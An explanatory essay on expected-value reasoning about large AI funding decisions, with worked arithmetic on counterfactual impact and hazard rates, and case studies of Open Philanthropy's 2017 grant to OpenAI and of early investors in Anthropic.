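# Expected-value reasoning about large funding for AI companies, national AI sectors, acceleration and slowdown

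## How to estimate the expected value of a funding decision

Expected-value reasoning is a method for choosing between actions whose results are uncertain. It means listing the possible outcomes of each action, judging how likely and how good or bad each one is, and comparing the probability-weighted totals. Insurers, businesses and charities have long worked this way. Spending on artificial intelligence is harder to assess than most decisions, partly because the outcomes that funders worry about include human extinction, and partly because informed people disagree about whether a given kind of spending makes things better or worse.

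A funder with a billion dollars, a less unusual sum now that AI has created new fortunes, could buy a stake in one AI company, hoping that a careful developer ends up ahead of careless ones. The funder could instead build up one country's AI sector, paying for data centres and researchers' salaries, so that the country has some say over the technology. A third option is to speed up AI development in general, to bring cures and economic growth sooner. A fourth is to fund a campaign to slow development down through a pause, a legal limit or an agreed pace. Acceleration and slowdown both have serious supporters, but they can hardly both be improvements at a given moment.

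### Expected value

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of paying $50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $5. In symbols, for an action A with possible outcomes o:

EV(A) = Σ P(o given A) × V(o)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected value, which it calls "expected utility", with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 percent. Suppose being dry but burdened scores 5, being wet scores 0, and being dry with free hands scores 10. Taking the umbrella is then worth 5 in any weather, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the same three outcomes score 4, 2 and 8 instead, the walker's order of preference is unchanged, but leaving the umbrella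 is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it is worth only 4, so the walker should leave it. A funder who knows only that survival is better than catastrophe, and that early cures are better than late ones, does not yet know enough to choose, because the choice also depends on how much better they are.

Here is an invented grant, in made-up units of value. It has a 10 percent chance of a gain of 100 units, a 5 percent chance of a loss of 150, and otherwise changes nothing:

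0.10 × 100 − 0.05 × 150 = 10 − 7.5 = +2.5

Raise the chance of the loss from 5 to 7 percent and leave the other figures alone:

0.10 × 100 − 0.07 × 150 = 10 − 10.5 = −0.5

The grant's expected value changes sign at a risk of 6⅔ percent, though in both versions the grant is more likely to help than to hurt. Evidence about a political campaign or a share purchase is unlikely to distinguish a 5 percent risk from a 7 percent one, and many disputes over AI funding depend on differences of about that size.

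Maximising expected value is the prevailing account of rational choice under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to it: unbounded value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. A funder weighing the risk of extinction may well face all four.

### What the money changes

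The sum should include only outcomes that the money causes. The counterfactual effect of funding is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a company would have hired 40 safety researchers anyway and hires 50 after a grant, the counterfactual effect is 10 researchers.

Charity evaluators have worked on this for longer than AI funders have. *Revisiting leverage* (2018), from GiveWell, an organisation that looks for cost-effective global health charities, gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on magic pills. This leads the government to spend another $5,000 on handing them out, and together they save 1,000 lives. Without the pills, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives. The charity's counterfactual effect is 1,000 − 250 = 750 lives for $5,000, or about $6.67 a life. GiveWell's 2011 method would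 add up everyone's costs and credit all 1,000 lives, which gives $10 a life. The counterfactual method is better, and in this example, where the charity draws in other people's money, it makes the charity look more effective.

Displacement is the opposite effect, in which one funder's money replaces money that someone else would have supplied. Buying a billion dollars of shares in an AI company may change little except who owns them if other investors were waiting to buy the same shares. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* describes a $10 million vaccination grant to a government that would have paid for the vaccines itself. The children get the same vaccines either way, so the grant in effect pays for whatever lower-priority programme the government funds with the money it saved.

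GiveWell has estimated this displacement for a malaria programme. It puts the chance that one of the two big international malaria funders would fund the programme if GiveWell did not at 20 percent in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65 percent in Togo. It also estimates that those funders' money, once freed, would do about 14 percent as much good elsewhere. On those two figures alone, a dollar in Sokoto keeps 1 − 0.20 × 0.86, or about 83 percent, of its apparent value, and a dollar in Togo keeps about 44 percent. GiveWell's overall estimates differ by more than that, at around 30 times the value of a cash transfer in Sokoto and 11 times in Togo, so displacement explains a good part of the gap and other local differences explain the rest.

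If someone else would have funded a project anyway, funding it does less good or less harm than it seems to. This argument can be used to criticise a good grant or excuse a bad investment. The excuse is incomplete, because the displaced money goes elsewhere, and an investor who misses out on one AI company may well invest in its rival. The probability that someone else would have paid is also uncertain. GiveWell admits that these adjustments involve more guesswork than most of its analysis, even in malaria control, where there are few main funders and it can check what happened to some programmes it turned down.

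The marginal effect of funding is what the next dollar does, given what people are already spending. A campaign may use its first million dollars to hire its only lobbyists and its hundredth million to buy one more round of advertisements. The opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of the same money. If the best alternative to buying a billion dollars in shares is funding safety research, the opportunity cost is whatever that research would have achieved. GiveWell accounts for opportunity cost by setting a threshold for most grants of ten times the value of cash transfers. The invented grant above, at +2.5 units, is a poor choice if the same money could produce 4 units elsewhere.

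### From money to a final outcome

Nobody can buy a lower risk of extinction directly. Money changes an intermediate outcome, such as a company's lead, a country's supply of chips or the passage of a law. The intermediate outcome changes the probability or the date of some final outcome, and the final outcome has a value. As a product:

Value of the funding = (change in the intermediate outcome) × (change in the final outcome per unit of that change) × (value of that change in the final outcome)

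The next step is to subtract the opportunity cost from the total. Because the factors are multiplied together, a single factor near zero makes the product small even when the stakes are very large.

Most disputes about sign concern the middle factor, which is whether the intermediate outcome helps. A careful company with a longer lead might spend the extra months on safety work, or its lead might frighten rivals into hurrying. If the second effect is larger, the middle factor is negative, and more effective spending does more harm. Money usually moves the intermediate outcome the way the funder intended, although a clumsy campaign can provoke a backlash. Almost everyone places positive value on avoiding a catastrophe, but if the chain ends in a date instead, the last factor can be negative too, since people disagree about whether earlier is better.

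*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) contains a real chain of this kind. Bores, a New York state legislator, began a campaign for Congress in October 2025. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires developers of very large AI models to follow safety plans and report incidents. Neyman guessed that Bores had a 1.6 percent chance of losing the primary by fewer than 1,000 votes, and that each additional vote would cost $300 in advertising. On those figures, $300,000 would buy 1,000 votes and raise the chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, at about $190,000 a point. Neyman then valued launch-day donations at two and a half times as much, because early strength attracts endorsements, and reduced their estimated effect by 10 percent in case opponents responded with money of their own. This lowered the estimate to roughly $85,000 a point.

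The rest of the chain runs from the seat in Congress to existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Neyman put the gap between wise and unwise US government decisions on AI at 5 percentage points of that risk, gave Congress a tenth of the government's weight, supposed that Bores would make Congress 2 percent better on AI, and doubled the result for what Bores might do in later offices:

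0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000

With the first link included, a donation of $85,000 buys a hundredth of that chance, or 1 in 500,000. As a rough opportunity-cost comparison, Neyman guessed that the $8.5 million price of a whole seat might instead create about ten new careers in AI governance, which would probably be worth substantially less than the seat.

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the first link with ranges instead of single numbers and found the structure reasonable. The middle half of the estimates for the cost of adding one percentage point to the chance of winning ran from $36,000 to $380,000. Dickens also noted that extra votes matter only if the race is close, and that the price of an election result is not what donors ultimately care about. The later links have much weaker support. Turnout figures and studies of campaign spending provide evidence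 about the cost of a vote, but the 5, 10 and 2 percent are one person's judgement. If Bores made Congress 1 percent worse on AI, say by passing a weak law that crowded out a better one, the same product would be −1 in 10,000.

The deduction for opponents' money now also looks small, as Dickens suspected at the time. Six days before the primary, Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that a group backed by OpenAI investors had spent more than $7 million against Bores, and that groups with some Anthropic money had spent more than $10 million supporting him. They attributed the opposition spending to Bores's legislation, so early donations may have had little to do with it. Even so, nobody can estimate the effect of one more dollar in such a race while holding everyone else's spending fixed.

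Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. A grant for safety research has an uncertain sign if the work might make models safer but might also reassure companies into moving faster. In 80,000 Hours' 2025 podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who now works at Anthropic, gave a similar example, in which a promising line of alignment research draws people away from another approach that would have worked. He put the odds that such work helps over the very long run at "worse than 51/49", but said 60/40 is more reasonable for effects of smaller scope. If an action could gain or lose the same amount, its expected value is a fifth of that amount at 60/40 and a fiftieth at 51/49.

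In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) tentatively puts the probability that AI safety work has done more good than harm so far at perhaps 60 percent. One item on the list is that people worried about AI safety helped to bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even with a 60 percent chance that the work has helped, its expected value is negative if the harms in the other 40 percent of cases are large enough.

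### Hazard rates

Estimates of what a slowdown is worth often describe catastrophe by its hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets out the arithmetic for an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month for twelve months gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe within the year is

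P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11

The answer is a little below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in an earlier month. The formula H = −ln(1 − P) converts a probability P back to a hazard H. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses it to set the baseline risk in its model. A 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386.

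Funders need to convert hazard into probability because their money changes the hazard, but they care about the change in probability. Halving a cumulative hazard of 1.386 lowers the probability from 75 percent to 50 percent, not 37.5. The same cut in hazard lowers the probability less when the remaining danger is high, because removing one source of danger does little good if another is likely to be fatal anyway. For example, taking 0.1 off a cumulative hazard of 0.12 lowers the probability by about 9 percentage points, while taking 0.1 off 1.386 lowers it by fewer than 3.

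Gan also separates two sources of hazard. State hazard builds up each month that a model of a given capability is in the world, and step hazard comes with each advance to a stronger model. If the same advances are spread evenly over twice as many months, the step hazard stays the same but the state hazard doubles, unless people use the time to make the models safer. A slowdown campaign can therefore raise H even if all its demands are met.

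### Whose lives count

As an invented example, suppose a slowdown would delay advanced AI by one year and cut the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point. Two people can accept both numbers and still disagree about whether to fund the slowdown.

On the impersonal view, which also counts the lives of people who would exist only if humanity survives, a one-year delay is well worth it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas realistic delays last for years or decades, so losing that time matters far less than a small chance of losing the whole future. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, so a reduction of half a point would justify 5 million.

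The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. Delay seriously harms this group because some of them will die while they wait. Bostrom (2026) builds a timing model on this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Half a percentage point of risk to roughly 8 billion people is 40 million expected deaths. If advanced AI would have prevented every death from the day it arrived, more people would die because of the year's delay than would be saved by it, and the verdict reverses.

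The assumption that AI would prevent all of those deaths in its first year is generous. If it prevented only half, the delay would cost 31 million lives and save 40 million, and the slowdown would come out ahead again. Whether the person-affecting view favours speed therefore depends on medical forecasts and on how much a year of delay reduces the risk. Bostrom granted in 2003 that mixed moral views might favour either speed or delay. If AI did prevent all of the deaths, a year of delay would break even on the person-affecting view when it cut the risk by a little under 0.8 of a percentage point. On the impersonal view, using Bostrom's figure, a cut of a ten-millionth of a percentage point would be enough.

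## Open Philanthropy's 30 million dollar grant to OpenAI in 2017

In March 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory a little over a year old. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, would join OpenAI's board. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee the laboratory's safety and governance work. The foundation received no shares in return.

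Open Philanthropy was mostly paying for influence. It thought general support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". OpenAI had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing this grant.

### What the funder expected

Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with an organisation that had top researchers, was already advancing the field and was trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. The foundation's technical advisers thought OpenAI and Google's DeepMind fitted that description best. It expected such laboratories to be essential for making AI safety a respectable research career, and for shaping policy if transformative AI came close. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about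 once a week and argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

The foundation came closest to an expected-value argument when it explained why the grant was so large. It was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large impact. It thought its work on AI would matter most if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, and that OpenAI would then be fairly likely to have far more influence than groups working only on AI risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, and thought a close relationship with OpenAI would prepare it for more situations than any single line of research could.

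Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation presented its informal relationships with OpenAI's staff as an advantage because they would help the two organisations communicate. They may well have helped, but they also made it harder for the foundation to estimate the partnership's benefits impartially.

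Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one after three years, before any renewal. In the thorough review, it would assess whether OpenAI had become a significant force for reducing AI risk, and whether the foundation's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI to become one.

### The estimate behind the grant

Open Philanthropy published no calculation, but its reasoning implies one of roughly this form:

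Value of the grant = p × V − A − E − C

Here p is the chance that the board seat changes a decision that matters, and V is the value of that change. A is the net harm, if any, from speeding up AI, E is the harm from appearing to endorse OpenAI, and C is the opportunity cost. The foundation stated the size of the grant, $30 million, but did not estimate any of these quantities.

| Input | What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 | Estimate given |
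|---|---|---|
| Chance that the seat changes an important decision (p) | OpenAI was fairly likely to be very important if transformative AI came soon, and the foundation could help shape its approach to safety | None |
| Value of the change (V) | A small chance of very large impact | None |
| Harm from speeding up AI (A) | No discussion | None |
| Harm from endorsement (E) | A footnote on the danger of seeming responsible for an organisation that depends on one's money | None |
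| Opportunity cost (C) | More promising than supporting any particular line of research | None |

Invented figures can illustrate how much these gaps matter. Suppose OpenAI had a 50 percent chance of becoming important, a critical decision had a 20 percent chance of reaching the board while a safety-minded director held the seat, and that director had a 10 percent chance of changing the result for the better. Then p is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 percent. If the changed decision lowered the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, the seat would lower it by 1 in 10,000 in expectation.

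On those figures, the grant does harm overall if acceleration and endorsement together raise the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. If they raise it by 2 in 10,000, the break-even probability is 2 percent even before counting the opportunity cost, and nobody in 2017 could have told a 1 percent chance from a 2 percent one.

### How much the money itself could change

The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that OpenAI spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. If the foundation paid its instalments on schedule, they equalled about 35 percent of OpenAI's spending in 2017 and 19 percent in 2018. These shares are much larger than the 3 percent cited by some people at the time, who described the grant as a cheap board seat and compared it with the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI's backers had announced.

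Most of the $1 billion announced for OpenAI never reached the nonprofit. Co-founder Elon Musk had urged the others to announce that figure and promised to cover whatever they could not raise. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI later said that as a nonprofit it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was therefore about 22 percent of the total.

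The grant was still tiny next to what OpenAI would soon need. According to OpenAI's (2024) timeline of its dispute with Musk, it realised in early 2017 that the compute for human-level AI would cost billions of dollars. The grant could help pay for the early research that attracted later investors, but it was too small to pay for the models they financed.

One critic compared this early research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has an assumed 1 percent chance of producing a result impressive enough to bring in the next big investor. With $105 million, OpenAI's chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99^105, or about 65 percent. Adding Open Philanthropy's $30 million would raise it to 1 − 0.99^135, or about 74 percent. If the full $1 billion had been available, success would have been almost certain without the grant, so the grant would have added almost nothing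 to the odds.

In the urn model, the grant has an effect of nine percentage points only if nobody else would have supplied the money. A defender of the grant, after rereading correspondence from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, thought it much more likely that other funders would have replaced the money, and put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at practically zero. The defender thought OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019, though the original donors might have given more instead. If the grant mainly postponed the search for investors, it may not have sped OpenAI up.

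### The dispute over acceleration

Karnofsky defended the grant on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in January 2023, when Patel asked about the risk of giving that does harm. He agreed that, all else equal, faster AI progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. The transcript is garbled where he ranks the grant against others, but he clearly did not count it among the worse ones.

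The claim that a less careful organisation would have taken OpenAI's place is hard to check. In 2017 the foundation's advisers had named only one other organisation, DeepMind, that clearly fitted their description, so it is unclear who would have replaced OpenAI or how quickly.

Some critics think that even a very small contribution to a race between AI companies could outweigh the grant's benefits. In an online exchange after ChatGPT's release, one critic suggested that making the race 0.001 percent faster might make the grant strongly harmful. A defender replied that this would be an excellent trade if the grant also made OpenAI 5 percent more focused on alignment. The critic then guessed that a 0.1 percent speed-up would do more harm than the 5 percent shift would do good, but admitted that a decent argument could change that view.

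Over a ten-year race, a speed-up of 0.001 percent is about 53 minutes, and one of 0.1 percent is a little over three and a half days. Someone could consistently accept the smaller speed-up in exchange for a 5 percent shift in OpenAI's focus and reject the larger one. Much of this disagreement is therefore about how large the speed-up was, and neither side had a measurement of the speed-up or the 5 percent shift.

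The defender also argued that people who joined OpenAI out of concern for the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, while the $30 million had done relatively little. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, provides some support for this. Forums for people worried about AI encouraged them to work at the leading laboratories, and several of OpenAI's most valuable advances began as safety projects, including code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.

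The importance of staff is a weaker argument for the grant than it may seem. Most of the staff would probably have worked at OpenAI anyway, as the defender pointed out, but a $30 million grant from a leading funder of AI safety also made working there seem respectable. If that endorsement caused just 1 percent of a one-year speed-up, it brought advanced AI forward by 3.65 days, the same as the 0.1 percent that the critic thought was too much.

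The worry about endorsement dates from the time of the grant. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that a laboratory with a billion dollars had little use for $30 million and must have wanted the foundation's approval. Tax filings show that OpenAI did not have a billion dollars and that the grant's $10 million a year was a third of its annual spending. The foundation's approval may still have been valuable. By the essay's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. One reader noted that it was sixty times the $500,000 that the foundation had given the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on the mathematics of safe AI.

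### What happened to the board seat

Karnofsky's vote carried the most weight early on. After Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI listed only four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Sam Altman and Karnofsky. The board then grew, and Karnofsky resigned in 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, he cited a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start the rival company Anthropic.

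*Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup* (Murgia, 2024) reports that Karnofsky invited Toner, a former colleague who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, to replace him on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy probably no longer had any right to the seat. Karnofsky described it to Patel as a seat "for a few years". Loeber thought the arrangement looked permanent, but a reader of the timeline replied that it had covered only three years. Karnofsky could recommend a successor, but the other directors could probably have refused.

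No public account seems to identify a decision that Karnofsky changed in his four years as a director. The defender who had reread the correspondence said that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but added that this kind of influence is hard to prove. OpenAI created its for-profit arm during those years, a governance decision as important as any it has faced. Karnofsky's contribution to its design does not appear to be public either.

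The board seat had its clearest effect in November 2023, two years after Karnofsky left it. Resignations had reduced the board to six members, and four of them (Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo) fired Altman as chief executive. The vote could have split three to three if an ally of Altman had held Toner's seat, but if the seat had been empty, the other three would still have been a majority of five.

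Toner told Murgia that the reasons for the firing were "trust and accountability and oversight". For example, the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that Toner repeated this under oath in 2026, during Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against OpenAI. At the same trial, according to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit company. Governance was one of the two things the grant was supposed to influence, so the firing fit the grant's purpose, even though the directors were not trying to stop a particular dangerous model.

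Altman returned within five days, and Toner had to resign. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* attributes the reversal to Microsoft, which was both an investor and a supplier, and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. According to the board's later chair, more than 95 percent of employees had asked for Altman's return. California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk* quotes Altman as later saying of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work". The attempt may also have weakened the board on safety, since Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's safety staff, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced.

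The in-depth review, due around 2020, does not appear to have been published. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's page on the grant still described it as a plan and gave no results. The foundation may have reviewed the grant privately. Karnofsky's remarks to Patel are the nearest public substitute, and he made them ten months before the board fired Altman.

### Judging the decision and judging its result

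A bet with a 10 percent chance of success is expected to fail nine times out of ten, so one failure says little about whether it was worth making. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the seat had a 10 percent chance of achieving something important and that it had only a 1 percent chance. The observer then learns that it achieved nothing. The probability of the more hopeful estimate falls from 50 percent to

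(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 48 percent

The board's failure in 2023 should therefore change opinions of the 2017 decision only slightly. How the board failed is more informative, because staff and investors could overrule other boards in the same way.

Some criticisms of the decision do not depend on hindsight. Open Philanthropy's published case for the grant did not mention that the money might speed up AI, although the grant was general support for an organisation whose main work was advancing AI. The foundation also did not explain how long it would keep its board seat, or what one director could do if the others disagreed. It could also have asked what would happen to its influence once much larger backers arrived. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023, more than 300 times the size of the grant.

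The foundation's prediction that probably looked boldest in 2017, that OpenAI could become extraordinarily important, was correct. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports that the company was valued at $852 billion by 2026. A funder who had dismissed that possibility would have forecast less accurately, even if keeping the $30 million had turned out to be the better choice. It would have been much harder to foresee that Karnofsky's relatives would found Anthropic, which ended his time on the board.

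People worried about AI still disagree about whether to sit on OpenAI's board. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano, one of the two advisers in the 2017 disclosure, to its board and its safety committee. The announcement mentions no grant. The committee has formal authority to halt the release of a model, a power Karnofsky is not known to have had. Christiano wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. Some critics replied that ties to OpenAI had already made safety researchers less candid, a harm that can arise even when nobody pays for a board seat.

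## Early investment in Anthropic by funders worried about AI

Anthropic, the rival company whose founding ended Karnofsky's time on OpenAI's board, raised much of its 2021 funding from people who feared the technology it was going to build. Its founders, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, had just left OpenAI. The investors bought shares, whereas Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI a grant, so an estimate of what their backing was worth has to include their profit.

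Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, a $124 million Series A, in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led the round. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites PitchBook data that valued the company at $461 million in 2021.

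Sam Bankman-Fried led the next round. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do good. Anthropic said the round raised $580 million. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), $500 million of that came from Bankman-Fried through his trading firm, Alameda Research. He therefore supplied 86 percent of the second round and 71 percent of the first $704 million Anthropic raised. Tallinn has since pointed out that these shares carried no votes. FTX collapsed in 2022, Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud, and the bankruptcy estate sold the shares for about $1.34 billion to repay creditors.

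### What an investor could hope to gain

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He told Semafor, in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but he also called its creation "proliferation" because another competitor might speed up the whole field. His general strategy, across investments in more than 100 startups, was to "displace money that doesn't care".

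The value of such an investment has four parts, and each needs its own test:

- Displacing less careful investors (D) helps only if those investors would have pushed the company in a worse direction, and only for as long as they stay out.
- A voice inside the company (B) is worth something if the company decides a matter differently because the investor, or someone the investor chose, spoke up.
- The company's own effect on safety and on the speed of the race (N) requires a comparison with a world in which the company is absent, smaller or later. The investor can claim only the fraction of that effect that the money caused (r).
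- Profit that the investor gives away (G) counts to the extent that it exceeds what an ordinary investment would have earned for the same causes, and arrives in time to be useful.

Value of the investment = D + B + r × N + G

D looks small in hindsight. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The entire first round was 0.15 percent of that sum, so Anthropic eventually took money from investors who weren't worried about AI anyway. Careful investors may still have mattered in the early years, when a company sets its habits. But Tallinn recalled that the founders did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to shape their initial strategy. If so, the founders were screening their investors, and Tallinn deserves only part of the credit for keeping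 others out.

### How easy access to capital shrinks an investor's effect

Tallinn's main defence is that his money was replaceable. In an online exchange in 2025, he wrote that critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would not have happened, or would have come much more slowly, without his investments. He argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they did several other companies started by people who left OpenAI. He thought the founders could have raised the same amount without him and Moskovitz, perhaps on better terms.

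Accounts of how the deal began differ. Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn among others, which suggests that there were other candidates. Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI. Google had invested $300 million by 2023, so capital was available by then, but the evidence for 2021 is thinner. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, both associated with effective altruism, led the first two rounds. This is consistent with the founders turning venture capitalists away, but also with venture capitalists not yet offering such sums.

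If other investors would have supplied most of the money anyway, r is small, and so is Tallinn's share of both the credit for Anthropic's safety research and the blame for any harm.

Research on impact investing, which aims for social benefit as well as profit, gives some reason to doubt that this early funding made a difference. In *When Can Impact Investing Create Real Impact?*, Paul Brest and Kelly Born (2013) argued that an investment has impact only if the enterprise achieves more, or better, than it would have without it. They thought this was more likely in private markets, where ordinary investors may overlook a promising company, than with shares in large listed companies. Anthropic was private in 2021, but investors were unlikely to overlook a company founded by people who had built GPT-3.

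Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated that shunning a listed company's shares barely changes the company's cost of capital. They advised investors who care about a company's conduct to hold its shares and use their rights of control. Someone who buys Anthropic's shares on the stock exchange today pays the previous owner, not Anthropic.

A venture capitalist could more easily have replaced Tallinn's money than his reputation. Tallinn thought it plausible, though unclear, that pointing to investors who shared the founders' concerns had helped Anthropic recruit. One researcher turned down a chance to invest, partly to avoid signalling approval of the company and partly for fear of becoming biased in its favour.

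Estimating each investor's effect separately can also understate their effect as a group. Suppose ten investors each supply a tenth of a round, and each correctly believes that the other nine would replace 90 percent of its contribution if it withdrew. Each then adds only 1 percent of the round, and their separate effects sum to 10 percent. But if all ten refused, the company would have to raise the whole round from other investors.

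Tallinn accepted that the criticism of his investments is fair if investors should choose as though setting a policy for everyone in a similar position. He associated this idea with functional decision theory, under which people should take into account that similar reasoners will reach similar decisions. The researcher who had declined to invest doubted that such theories apply to people, because their decisions depend on too many other things. But Tallinn still thought venture capital would have replaced the whole group of investors, a question that can be considered without any special decision theory.

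### Influence without control

Tallinn had sat on the board of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. He did not take a seat on Anthropic's board, and argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as someone who shared his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. Moskovitz was an observer, who could attend meetings but not vote, according to a New York Times article excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

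An early public test of this influence came in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause their most advanced work for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other laboratories he had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn concluded that "Plan A failed" and complained about companies that were concerned in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He also credited Anthropic with holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. No public evidence suggests that an investor had asked for the delay.

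Moskovitz may have relied on a promise that Anthropic never made. By one account, he sincerely believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities, but several employees remembered this only as an early strategic priority. Investors who fund a company largely because they expect restraint should ask for it in the shareholders' agreement.

*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that Anthropic's founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters when the company listed, and that an independent trust can appoint a majority of the directors. Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote the founders on those matters, whether or not they are careful about AI risk. In 2025 critics complained that the trust had been slow to use its power and had favoured technology executives over safety specialists. An Anthropic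 employee replied that the trust did have formal control and was right to take a few months to find good directors. Formal control may not be enough, though, since OpenAI's board also had it when it fired Altman in 2023, and he returned as chief executive within days.

### Does a safety-minded company help?

N is the hardest part of the estimate, because people disagree even about whether it is positive or negative. Anthropic's founders believed that researchers need large models to make large models safe. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models, researchers can't find it by studying small ones. When Anthropic announced its second funding round, it argued that abrupt changes in what language models can do as they grow showed the need to study safety at scale.

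Critics reply that safety researchers need access to frontier models but do not need to run a company that builds and sells more of them. A long 2025 critique found no safety breakthrough at Anthropic that could justify accelerating AI development. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 called the critique one-sided, defended the importance of the company's published research, and said commercial success could be part of a good safety strategy.

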